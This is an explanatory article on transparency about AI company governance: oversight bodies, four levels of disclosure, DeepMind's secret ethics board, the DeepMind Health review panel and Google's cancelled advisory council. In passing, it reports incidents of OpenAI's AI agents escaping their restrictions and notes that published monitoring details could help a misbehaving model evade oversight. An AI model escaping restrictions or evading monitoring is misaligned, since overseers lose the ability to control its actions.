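# Pressure for Transparency About AI Lab Governance and What Disclosure Has Delivered

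## What an AI company can disclose about its governance, and who has asked

Governance disclosure in the AI industry means publishing who oversees an AI company, what powers those overseers have and how they make decisions. It is separate from disclosure about the technology, such as the data behind a model or its safety test scores, so a company can publish a great deal about its models while disclosing almost nothing about who could stop it from releasing one.

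Demands for disclosure go back to 2014, when Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind, reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board, and then would not say who sat on it. Since then people have put similar questions to OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Microsoft, Meta and others. The questions have grown more pressing because the public never sees much of what these companies do with their strongest systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that increasingly run highly capable models in-house to automate their own research, with little outside oversight.

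### The bodies that oversee an AI company

Like any company, an AI developer has a board of directors, which sets strategic priorities, is responsible for overseeing risk and can replace senior executives. Boards often delegate the detailed work to an audit or risk committee. But many directors work part-time and know mostly what management tells them. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, cite this as a reason to give directors an independent ally inside the company.

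An AI company's board may sit under a non-profit parent or a trust, whose main power is to choose directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time. The Foundation also houses a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practice across both organisations. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board.

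An internal review committee consists of employees. Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which had 20 members when Schuett and colleagues wrote, advises the company's leadership on AI. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key part in deciding how to release AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes. Employees know whom to ask and can get access to documents. But management can disband such a committee at any time, and members who keep objecting may worry about their careers.

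Outsiders on an advisory panel can make recommendations but not decisions. Google announced a panel with eight members and closed it a week later. A company can also give outsiders binding powers by signing a contract. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of one case, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions about what stays up on Facebook and Instagram. But they point out that if Meta ignored the board, the worst legal consequence would be liability for breach of contract.

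*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, proposes a safety officer, a role other industries usually call chief risk officer. This person would run the process for managing risk but make none of the risky decisions, because someone with a product deadline to meet is poorly placed to question the schedule. The framework also proposes internal and external auditors to test whether the arrangement works, since without regular checks it can exist only for show.

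### Four levels of disclosure

Companies vary widely in how much they disclose about their governance bodies. Disclosure has four levels: that a body exists, who sits on it, what it is allowed to do, and what it decided and why. For example, Tarn, an invented company, sells a language model, employs 400 people and has a Safety Council that reviews each new model before release.

Suppose Tarn announces only that the Safety Council exists. An outsider can ask Tarn for more information and can notice if the Council later disappears from the website, but she cannot tell whether it meets every month or has never met.

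Now Tarn publishes the names of the five members. One is the chief executive, another owns shares, and the other three are professors, none of whom has worked on computer security. An outsider still can't tell how anyone votes, but can see who would have to vote against their own interest and which subjects no member knows well. The outsider can also write to the members and notice when one of them leaves. In practice, companies sometimes publish members' job titles instead of their names. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, does this in its safety framework (a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models), which lists the members of its Frontier AI Governance Board as the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study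 that grades such documents, gave G42 75% for reporting its governance structure. The titles show that all four members are company officers, which matters more than their names.

Next Tarn publishes the Council's charter. The Council may delay a release by up to ninety days. The chief executive may overrule it after informing the board of directors, and also appoints and dismisses the Council's members. Outsiders can now see that this control over membership weakens the Council's power to delay. They can also check events against the charter. If Tarn releases a model halfway through a review and nobody informed the board, someone has broken the charter. Procedural details matter too. Schuett and colleagues give the example of the quorum, the number of members who must be present for a vote. If it is set too high, the body may be unable to act. A change in a committee's powers can also matter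 a lot. In September, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would go from making recommendations to supervising safety evaluations, with authority to delay a launch until the company had dealt with its concerns.

Finally, Tarn publishes a decision. In March the Council voted three to two to hold back a model for six weeks because tests of its usefulness to hackers were unfinished, and the chief executive accepted the decision. An outsider can compare this account with the charter, the actual release date and whatever staff or competitors later reveal about the tests. Few companies disclose this much. Meta's Oversight Board, whose rules are unusually public, keeps its minutes private, though it has sometimes let reporters into meetings. Fortune (2024) reported that when OpenAI created its safety committee in May 2024, it promised a public update on the recommendations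 it had adopted, in a manner "consistent with safety and security". That promise did not cover the recommendations the company rejected, which would tell an outsider more about the committee's influence.

The levels usually build on one another, but disclosure doesn't always follow that order. For example, a leak can expose a decision before anyone outside the company knows who made it.

### Who has asked, and what for

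Reporters were the first to ask. They want names and facts to test a company's statements against, and they often get neither. In September 2026, after several incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restrictions, the news site TechCrunch asked the company what Zico Kolter, the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, thought of its approach to safety. His view matters because the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. OpenAI did not reply, according to a Ukrainian account of the story, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). Reporters have no way to force an answer. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), a study of American disclosure laws, bases its case for legislation on this limit, arguing that journalists and consumer groups can find and spread missing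 information but only government can compel its disclosure.

Academics mostly want to compare governance structures. Schuett and colleagues study how the design of an ethics board affects its ability to reduce risk, and a large share of their examples come from Meta's Oversight Board, presumably because its bylaws are public. Campaign groups and safety non-profits want a standard to hold companies to. Campos and colleagues argue that without disclosure neither the public nor regulators can judge whether a company manages its risks adequately, and they ask companies to publish their governance structure and the risks they pose to society.

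Employees also need information about governance. If they find a serious flaw, they need to know which body can act on a warning and whether they will lose their jobs for raising it. After OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Their requests included clear internal procedures and the freedom to raise concerns without fear.

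Investors want to know who controls the company they have invested in, and whether anyone there may put safety or some public purpose ahead of their returns. Listed companies in the United States and elsewhere must already disclose some of this in their annual reports. Legislators want to know whether companies can handle severe risks, and they have begun to address this in law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for some governance information.

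### The case for publishing and the case for withholding

Disclosing who sits on a company's oversight bodies can expose conflicts of interest. OpenAI's safety committee at first included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose launches it was to review. Because the membership was public, anyone could see the conflict, and Altman left the committee in September 2024. A subtler case came two years later, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, would join its board and the committee. The Foundation also disclosed his post at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that has tested OpenAI's safeguards, according to Charnock and colleagues. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Christiano would misuse either position, but the disclosure lets people ask how he will keep the two apart.

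Publication also lets outsiders check a company's promises because, as Charnock and colleagues argue, it creates a record against which they can assess later claims and conduct. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A company can meet that standard on governance only if it has published its overseers' powers and decisions. The risk is that companies publish principles only for show, a practice critics call ethics washing.

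Some reasons for withholding information are legitimate. Publicity can expose individual members to pressure. Google's panel collapsed in a week, after employees petitioned against two of its members. Had Google kept the eight names private, the panel would probably have survived with those two still on it, and whether that would have been better depends on what one thought of them. But being public also gives members leverage, because a resignation from a secret board would put no public pressure on the company. When Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, nine of the eleven members resigned publicly.

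Full openness can also inhibit honest conversation, as Ananny and Crawford (2018) warn in *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as an ideal. Charnock and colleagues report a related concern from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that a company required to publish what it finds about its own governance may stop investigating it thoroughly.

Companies also cite trade secrets and security as reasons not to disclose. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Graham and colleagues (2003) observe that disclosure often conflicts with protecting proprietary information and personal privacy. For AI, Charnock and colleagues add that details of a company's research workflow could help competitors, and details of its monitoring could help hackers or a misbehaving model evade it.

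The strength of these objections depends on what a company would publish. Pressure on members is an objection to publishing names. Candour and security are objections to publishing deliberations, especially when a committee has held back a model because of a flaw that someone could still exploit. None of these objections seems to apply to a charter. Publishing a rule that a committee may delay a launch by ninety days exposes no safeguard and embarrasses no member, so a company that keeps its overseers' powers secret needs some other reason.

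Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a general summary of sensitive material and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence, as in financial audits. They concede that a report may be hard to verify without access to the systems it describes. Reporters, staff and small investors would also have to trust that someone had read the confidential version.

### When disclosure changes conduct

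Publishing a fact does not oblige anyone to act on it. In the 2004 study, Fung and colleagues describe what they call the action cycle. A rule makes an organisation release new information. Users notice the information, weigh it and change what they do. The organisation then notices that change, weighs it and responds. The cycle can fail at any step. Fung and colleagues also say that a disclosure rule has effects if it changes behaviour at all, but is effective only if the change significantly advances the rule's purpose.

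The clearest success Fung and colleagues describe is in Los Angeles County, which from 1997 required restaurants to show a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C, kitchens got cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Diners saw the grade when choosing where to eat, understood it at a glance and could easily go to another restaurant. Fung and colleagues rate hospital report cards in New York and Pennsylvania, which had none of these advantages, as ineffective. Few patients knew about the report cards, many had little choice of hospital, and most kept relying on family and friends.

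Of the eight disclosure systems in the study, mortgage lending is a better comparison for AI governance than either of these cases, since few people choose a chatbot by the composition of a board committee. A federal law of 1975, which Congress strengthened in 1989, requires banks to report their lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood. Community groups, rather than ordinary borrowers, used the figures to build public cases against particular banks and then negotiate with them. Regulators consulted the same data when a bank wanted permission to merge. The study rates the system highly effective and attributes much of its success to the anti-discrimination rules behind it, since community groups alone may have lacked the power to make banks change. By analogy, facts about an AI company's overseers should matter most when they reach someone with leverage over the company, such as a regulator,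 a court, a large investor or employees it cannot easily replace.

A disclosure rule can also have unwanted effects. After 1986, American factories had to report the weight of toxic chemicals they released. Journalists treated the totals as a measure of danger and printed lists of the worst polluters, so managers had reason to reduce the weight of their releases rather than the risk. Some changed only how they estimated their releases. An AI company under pressure to show good governance could similarly appoint distinguished people to a panel and give it nothing to decide.

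Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, later widened the evidence to eighteen policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. A review in The American Prospect lists the book's conditions for success, which include a prospect of agreed measures of performance and users with the will and capacity to act. AI governance does poorly on the first of these, since no one has settled what a good safety committee looks like. The book's theory also describes government mandates with standard formats and regular updates, whereas most of what AI companies have published about their overseers has been voluntary, with timing and wording they chose themselves. Such disclosure will probably work less well than the laws in the study.

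Ananny and Crawford are even more sceptical. They wrote about algorithms, but several of their ten limits of transparency also apply to companies. Exposure does little to an organisation that can tolerate the shame, and the public may grow more cynical if misconduct continues in plain view. An organisation can hide an important page among hundreds of unimportant ones. Any disclosure can also go out of date, as the list of members that OpenAI published in May 2024 had by September.

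For any attempt to open up an AI company, there are four things to find out: what people asked for, what the company published, who used it, and what changed. The last is the hardest to establish, because a company may act before publication, or afterwards for unrelated reasons. American manufacturers promised deep cuts in toxic releases nearly a year before the first figures came out. If Tarn's chief executive leaves the Safety Council a month after a newspaper prints the five names, the article may have prompted it, or a lawyer preparing the company for the stock market may have advised it.

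## Press questions: the Google DeepMind ethics board

Reporters' longest-running attempt to learn who oversees an AI company concerns the ethics board that Google agreed to set up when it bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do every kind of intellectual work at least as well as people can. Neither company confirmed the board when they announced the sale. The news came from *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014), which the subscription site The Information published the same evening.

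### The first questions

Other outlets picked up the story. SlashGear's *Google's acquisition of AI startup DeepMind reportedly leads to ethics board plans* attributed it to two people familiar with the deal. DeepMind had reportedly pushed for the board, which would decide what Google could do with the technology, a lot of power for Google to give up in a £400 million acquisition. Neither Google nor DeepMind endorsed this description of the board.

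Ten days after the sale, two academics, Lin and Selinger (2014), asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what could have worried DeepMind enough to insist on a board. They wondered about a link with the seven robotics companies Google had bought the previous December, one of which, Boston Dynamics, held contracts with the US military. They conceded that Google might only want a better search engine. They had too little information to choose between these explanations, and remarked that gossip fills an information vacuum.

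In a remark quoted in Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*, Patrick Lin, who ran an ethics research group at California Polytechnic State University, said such a board should merely raise issues that the designers of AI tools might not consider. So from the start outsiders were discussing two different kinds of board, one that could forbid Google from using the technology in some way and one that only gave advice. Google could have settled the matter with a short statement. A post on a Harvard-hosted blog, *Google DeepMind society too must ask more ethical questions* (2014), welcomed the board but argued that the public should not leave the thinking to Google.

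### Three years of asking

The Guardian had asked DeepMind and Google for information about the board many times before it published *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised* in January 2017, and had received one answer on the record. At a January 2016 press conference about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, a reporter asked Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, whether the company would make anything about the board public. Hassabis said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but that it was internal and discussed confidential matters. He said its main purpose at that stage was to educate its members, so there was nothing major to announce, although DeepMind might say more in future.

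This answer about the board's work does not fit the account that leaked in 2014. If the members were still learning the subject two years after the sale, the board was not deciding what Google could do with the technology. Either the 2014 sources had overstated its powers or it had not begun to use them.

A year later The Guardian asked whether DeepMind stood by what Hassabis had said. A spokesperson replied that it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI, and that these experts needed time to catch up with the field. Hassabis had called the board internal, which could still be true if outsiders sat on it under a duty of confidence, but readers had no names to check. The paper pointed out that Lucid.AI, a small Texan company, had made public the six members of its ethics board, who included Liz Gibbons of Unicef and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. When it asked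 DeepMind again for details, the company declined to comment.

Business Insider also asked about the board's membership. In 2015 Suleyman said that he wanted to publish the members' names. In December 2016 the names were still secret, according to a Nature World News summary of Business Insider's reporting. Suleyman instead said that the board would concentrate on fully general learning systems and that the risks it would consider were decades away. When asked what gave Google the right to choose the members without outside oversight, he said he had put the same question to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. In his reported answers, he did not say whether Google, the other founders or the members themselves had objected to publication.

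Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, gave reporters a reason to keep asking about the board. He told The Guardian that, as far as he knew, Google's offer had not been the best in purely financial terms, and that DeepMind chose Google partly because it promised a neutral board to oversee and advise on the company's future work. Tallinn was not privy to the negotiations, so his account is second-hand. If he was right, DeepMind's shareholders accepted less money in return for the board. That gave them a stronger claim than any newspaper to know whether Google had kept its promise, but they lost the means to insist on an answer when they sold their shares.

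Tallinn called such boards a "partial solution". He worried about an arms race in autonomous weapons and doubted that giving control of powerful AI to the highest bidder would turn out well.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had done much to spread concern about advanced AI, defended the silence about the board. He told The Guardian that because the board was meant for long-term issues, doing the work well probably mattered more than doing it quickly. He also credited DeepMind with something new, saying he could think of no other small group that had joined a large company and set up a mechanism to ensure the company used the group's inventions ethically. His point about speed is fair, but it doesn't justify secrecy, since a board can publish its members' names on the first day and still take ten years over its judgments. Bostrom also acknowledged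 that he was defending the arrangement without knowing what was happening inside Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### What DeepMind offered instead

DeepMind did not disclose the names of this board's members, but it published a good deal about other bodies. It named the reviewers of its health work with British hospitals. In 2016 it helped found the Partnership on AI, an industry association, along with Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. Suleyman became one of the Partnership's two interim chairs and said it would complement the internal board, not replace it.

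In October 2017, DeepMind launched DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit with six independent fellows, eight full-time researchers and nine partner institutions. DeepMind planned to expand the unit to 25 staff and promised to publish all its research, on topics such as algorithmic bias, accountability and autonomous weapons. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* found no sign that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work. The unit studied AI's effects on society and had no say in what the company built or sold.

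On the day of the launch, Suleyman told Wired UK that the older, secret board dealt with the ethics of AGI, which he put 10 to 30 years away. This was DeepMind's clearest statement yet of the board's remit. The reviewers of DeepMind's hospital projects had been named, but no publicly known body oversaw its other existing work, including what it did for Google's data centres.

The reporters' questions may have encouraged DeepMind to be more open about these newer groups, since it set them up while the press was criticising it for secrecy. But DeepMind never extended that openness to the board the reporters had asked about.

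### The contract and the bid for independence

The most detailed account of the board's powers came from a journalist who relied on individual sources instead of asking the company. For *DeepMind and Google*, published in The Economist's magazine 1843, Hodson spoke in 2019 to 25 people, including current and former employees and investors, most of them anonymously. One source familiar with DeepMind's sale to Google described the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract drawn up by London barristers that the two companies had signed the year before the sale. The agreement placed DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, under the control of an Ethics Board, so that Google could not take it over unilaterally. Another source said all three founders sat on the board.

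DeepMind refused to answer a detailed list of questions about the contract. It said only that ethics oversight and governance had been a priority "from the earliest days". Hassabis turned down several requests for an interview.

Hodson's account rests on one source for the contract and one for the founders' seats, but it would explain the earlier statements. A panel with strong legal rights over something that nobody has built yet can do little in the meantime except educate itself. The account would also mean that Tallinn's "neutral" board was less neutral than he thought, because three of its members ran the laboratory it was supposed to oversee. The founders probably saw it differently, because they considered Google the danger and wanted seats on the board to keep some control over the technology.

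DeepMind's independence had been tested a few months earlier, in a part of the business that the agreement did not seem to cover. Google announced a new health division on 8 November 2018, and news that the division would absorb DeepMind Health followed five days later. DeepMind would not say when the discussions had begun, but its partner hospitals are public bodies, and freedom of information requests showed that they had received three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patient data with Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind answered that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent.

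In *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson writes that Page agreed to a "safety council" that included Musk, and that it met only once, at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. He lists Page, Hassabis, Eric Schmidt (then Google's chairman) and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among those who attended. This council is almost certainly the ethics board under another name, but Google has never confirmed the meeting or the list, and the story comes from Musk's side of a long quarrel. Hassabis said in January 2016 that the board had convened, so if it met only once, that meeting had already taken place when he described its progress.

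Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* catalogues emails from the same period that emerged in the lawsuit over whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission. In November 2015 Musk suggested calling the laboratory that became OpenAI "Freemind", to contrast it with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Two years later his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". The board existed to prevent roughly that danger, but it did not reassure Musk, who was apparently one of its members.

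In May 2021 Parmy Olson of The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for more independence and had lost. The founders had suggested, among other ideas, a legal structure used by non-profits, because they thought a single company should not control an AI as powerful as the one they hoped to build. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had spent on DeepMind, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. DeepMind's public accounts showed a loss of £477 million for 2019. Anyone can read those accounts, but no rule required DeepMind to publish the agreement about who would control its technology.

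Hassabis gave staff the news on a video call in April. He also told them that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses, according to an extract from the Journal's story in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Olson identified this board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. DeepMind told The Verge in a statement that it had "explored different structures" over the years and was proud to have both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

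So the founders, who had wanted a check on Google in 2014, ended up under a council of Google's own executives. The fate of the older board is unclear. The Verge noted that the Journal's report did not mention the board's status, and Google has never confirmed whether it dissolved the board, whether the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement existed, or whether the agreement is still in force.

Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks* relays that Google confirmed one member of the new council, Suleyman, who had by then left DeepMind for Google. Even one name was useful. Suleyman had gone on leave from DeepMind in 2019 after employees complained of bullying. When Insider reported on the complaints in 2021, Tech Brew (2021) could mention them alongside his promotion at Google and his seat on the council. Readers could then ask whether he was a good choice to judge other people's conduct, which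 they could not ask about the unnamed members of the 2014 board.

### The promise about weapons

The sale to Google reportedly came with another condition, that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned that year, recounts an interview with Hassabis in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. The interviewer told Hassabis that he had signed such a contract in 2014, and that Google now sold DeepMind's technology to several militaries, including those of the United States and Israel. Hassabis did not dispute that the contract had existed. He denied having compromised, said the world had become much more dangerous, and maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles". In his view, the principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

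Turner objects that this is not a principle, since a principle is something a person commits to in advance. The published texts support him on the facts. Google's 2018 AI Principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In February 2025 Google removed those prohibitions and announced the change in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. As of 2022, DeepMind's own Operating Principles had also ruled out work on weapons. Outsiders can spot the reversal only because the company had published the earlier versions, and they cannot check the 2014 contract in the same way.

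In the spring of 2026, with the Pentagon pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for a purely advisory internal review body with seven senior members. Google Cloud, which sells to governments, would have had two seats, and the body could have delayed a contract by no more than ten days. Its main defence was disclosure to staff. Any decision by management to override the body would have been disclosed in a yearly report to all AI employees. Before abolishing the body, management would have had to give notice and reveal which of its findings were still outstanding. Turner designed these rules so that nobody could weaken the body as quietly as, in his opinion, Google had weakened its 2018 principles.

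Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. According to Turner they never did, although he admits that readers cannot verify his account of private conversations. In late April the press reported that Google had signed a classified agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement says that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Turner learned of it from a group chat. He writes that Google never announced it to staff.

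His essay also includes a counterexample, Google's withdrawal in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Bloomberg, which saw internal records, reported that the decision had followed an ethics review, although the official reason in those records was a lack of resources. Some reviewers at Google can apparently stop a project, or at least help to stop one, and examples like this could help the company build trust in its internal reviews.

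### What Google DeepMind publishes now

DeepMind's fullest disclosure about its own decision-making was *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022). The post describes the Institutional Review Committee, which met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and safety and security experts.

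They chose AlphaFold as their example. Before deciding how to release it, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields from biosecurity to human rights. The experts argued that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, because so many practical barriers remained, and many of them favoured free access for everyone. They also persuaded DeepMind to include low-confidence predictions, which it had considered leaving out, and to label them clearly. The committee then endorsed a set of releases, including open code and a free database that now holds over 200 million structures.

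The post shows what the committee endorsed, who influenced the decision and why. That is fourth-level disclosure, far more than the 2014 board provided. But the case was easy to publish, since AlphaFold was a major success and the committee approved. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write that reviewers regularly suggest changing or slowing down work, but they give no example. They also don't name the committee's members. Neither did Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, who described them by profession in TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023).

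The main group described in Google DeepMind's current summary, *Responsibility & Safety*, is the Responsibility and Safety Council. The company calls it a "longstanding internal review group", and it is probably the same committee under a new name. Ibrahim co-chairs it with Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. An AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg works with it on extreme risks from future systems. The table shows where these bodies and the 2014 board fall on the four levels of disclosure.

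| Body | That it exists | Who sits on it | What it may do | What it decided and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board (2014) | DeepMind confirmed it after a leak | Never published | No charter; anonymous sources describe legal control over AGI | Nothing published |
| Institutional Review Committee (as described in 2022) | Published | Professions, no names | Evaluates projects, papers and collaborations | One case, AlphaFold, with reasons |
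| Responsibility and Safety Council (as described in 2026) | Published | Two co-chairs | Evaluates work against Google's AI Principles and advises teams | No decisions in the summary |
| AGI Safety Council (as described in 2026) | Published | Its leader | Works with the other council on extreme risks | No decisions in the summary |

The column on powers is the weakest. Google DeepMind says that the Responsibility and Safety Council advises and partners with teams, which suggests that it cannot stop a launch, but the summary leaves out who can and what happens when a team ignores the advice. The Council judges projects against the AI Principles, so when Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from them in 2025, it also changed the standard the Council applies. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) introduced Google's latest public account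 of how it applies those principles. King co-chairs the Council, so she was reporting in part on her own work.

The people and departments around these councils have since changed. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become its chairman, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that it was putting Koray Kavukcuoglu, the first author of the AlphaFold post, in charge of the laboratory. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune for *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. One said many colleagues were upset about losing some of the separation from Alphabet.

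Later that month The Wall Street Journal obtained an internal email about DeepMind's responsibility unit, a group of about 90 people that tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google was moving the unit into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) reports that staff had told managers the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of the Gemini teams' work. If King runs the unit, as her title suggests, a co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council would now work in Google's lobbying department.

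## Advisory panels with published members

While DeepMind was refusing to name the members of its ethics board, it named the nine outsiders who reviewed DeepMind Health, its unit that built software for British hospitals. Google, Axon, Meta and OpenAI have also published the names of outside advisers. Naming advisers is only the second of the four levels of disclosure, and these companies differed widely in what else they published and how they treated the advice.

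### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind announced the panel in February 2016, together with the health unit. The members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet; Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist; and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament whom the others elected as chair. Suleyman picked all nine personally and wrote that he had looked for people "who could be angry and critical".

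The reviewers' terms were unusually generous, as the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) explained in its first annual report. They signed no non-disclosure agreement, could talk to the press whenever they liked, and chose their own subjects. Their only duty was to publish a report each year. They were unpaid but had a budget of £50,000 for a secretariat and outside experts. Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some convincing. In reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society urged other companies that handle sensitive data to copy the arrangement.

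The reviewers' hardest subject was Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury. In late 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital, sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test the app, and a New Scientist article about the transfer caused a scandal the following April. The reviewers hired a law firm and had DeepMind show it the unredacted contracts. The lawyers concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, so the hospital was responsible for any breach of data protection law. The day before the reviewers' report came out, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the hospital had broken the law.

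The campaign group medConfidential compared the report to DeepMind saying "It wasn't me! Ask my mum". According to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*, Jon Baines, who chaired an association of data protection officers, generally approved of the findings but thought the panel needed a data protection specialist. He could see that it lacked one because DeepMind had published the members' names.

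The reviewers also paid a security firm to examine the app, the code and the data centre. It found eleven weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity, and the reviewers published its reports in full. Huppert recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that when he asked Microsoft's health business whether it would do the same, Microsoft replied that it had no need to, because it knew its software was secure.

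DeepMind answered the first report point by point in DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017). It dealt with the security weaknesses and published its next hospital contracts, as the reviewers had recommended. Outsiders could read the reviewers' advice, their evidence and the company's reply, which was more than any other AI company offered at the time.

The second report, published in June by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), raised the harder problem of what would happen if Alphabet ordered the unit to do something it had promised not to do, or if a new chief executive dropped the promises. The reviewers recommended finding a way to make public commitments last through a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. They had correctly identified the weakness but had no power to fix it, and their panel ended when the unit moved to Google that November, a move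 Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google*. In a news report reprinted in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, DeepMind explained that the panel had been a governance structure for a British entity, whereas the unit would now be part of something global.

The reviewers' independence had already shrunk a little. In 2018 they accepted an annual payment of £6,157 each, agreed to give DeepMind five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, and left the final say on new members to Suleyman, DeepMind's head of applied AI. The payment made sense because several reviewers could not afford to keep working for free. The rule on new members is harder to defend because it let an executive choose who would review his work.

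By April 2019 The Wall Street Journal was reporting that some members had also questioned how much information they received, how much their recommendations counted and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* adds that Google had considered restructuring the panel before ending it. Huppert traces part of the problem to the reviewers' freedom from a confidentiality clause, which made the panel distinctive. They had a right to know what happened inside DeepMind Health, but without such a clause nobody could tell them about Alphabet matters covered by non-disclosure agreements. Those matters presumably included the plan to move the unit. Promising to keep only specific plans secret until the company announced them might have got the reviewers more information without silencing them.

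Huppert calls the experiment "a mixed bag". He credits the panel with improving how the unit worked, but not with showing the public that the unit deserved trust. Journalists, used to sanitised reports, tended to treat each mild criticism as a hint of something worse. Neither of the groups that took over the unit's work set up an equivalent panel.

### Google's eight-member council

On 26 March 2019, Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* introduced a company-wide panel, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, to consider hard questions under the company's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and William Burns, a former American diplomat. They were to meet four times that year, and 9to5Google reported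 that Google would publish a summary of the discussions. Google described their role as providing "diverse perspectives to inform our work" and gave them no formal powers.

Two of the appointments drew immediate criticism, as MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* describes. Dyan Gibbens ran Trumbull, which develops autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had recently protested against supplying the US Air Force with AI for analysing drone footage. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and critics objected most to her statements about transgender people. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew on 30 March, writing on Twitter that the council was not the right forum for him. Two days later Google employees published a petition to remove James, which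 more than 2,000 of them signed. Floridi, who stayed on the council, publicly called her appointment a grave error. On 4 April Google told Vox that the council couldn't function as it had wanted, and cancelled it before it had ever met.

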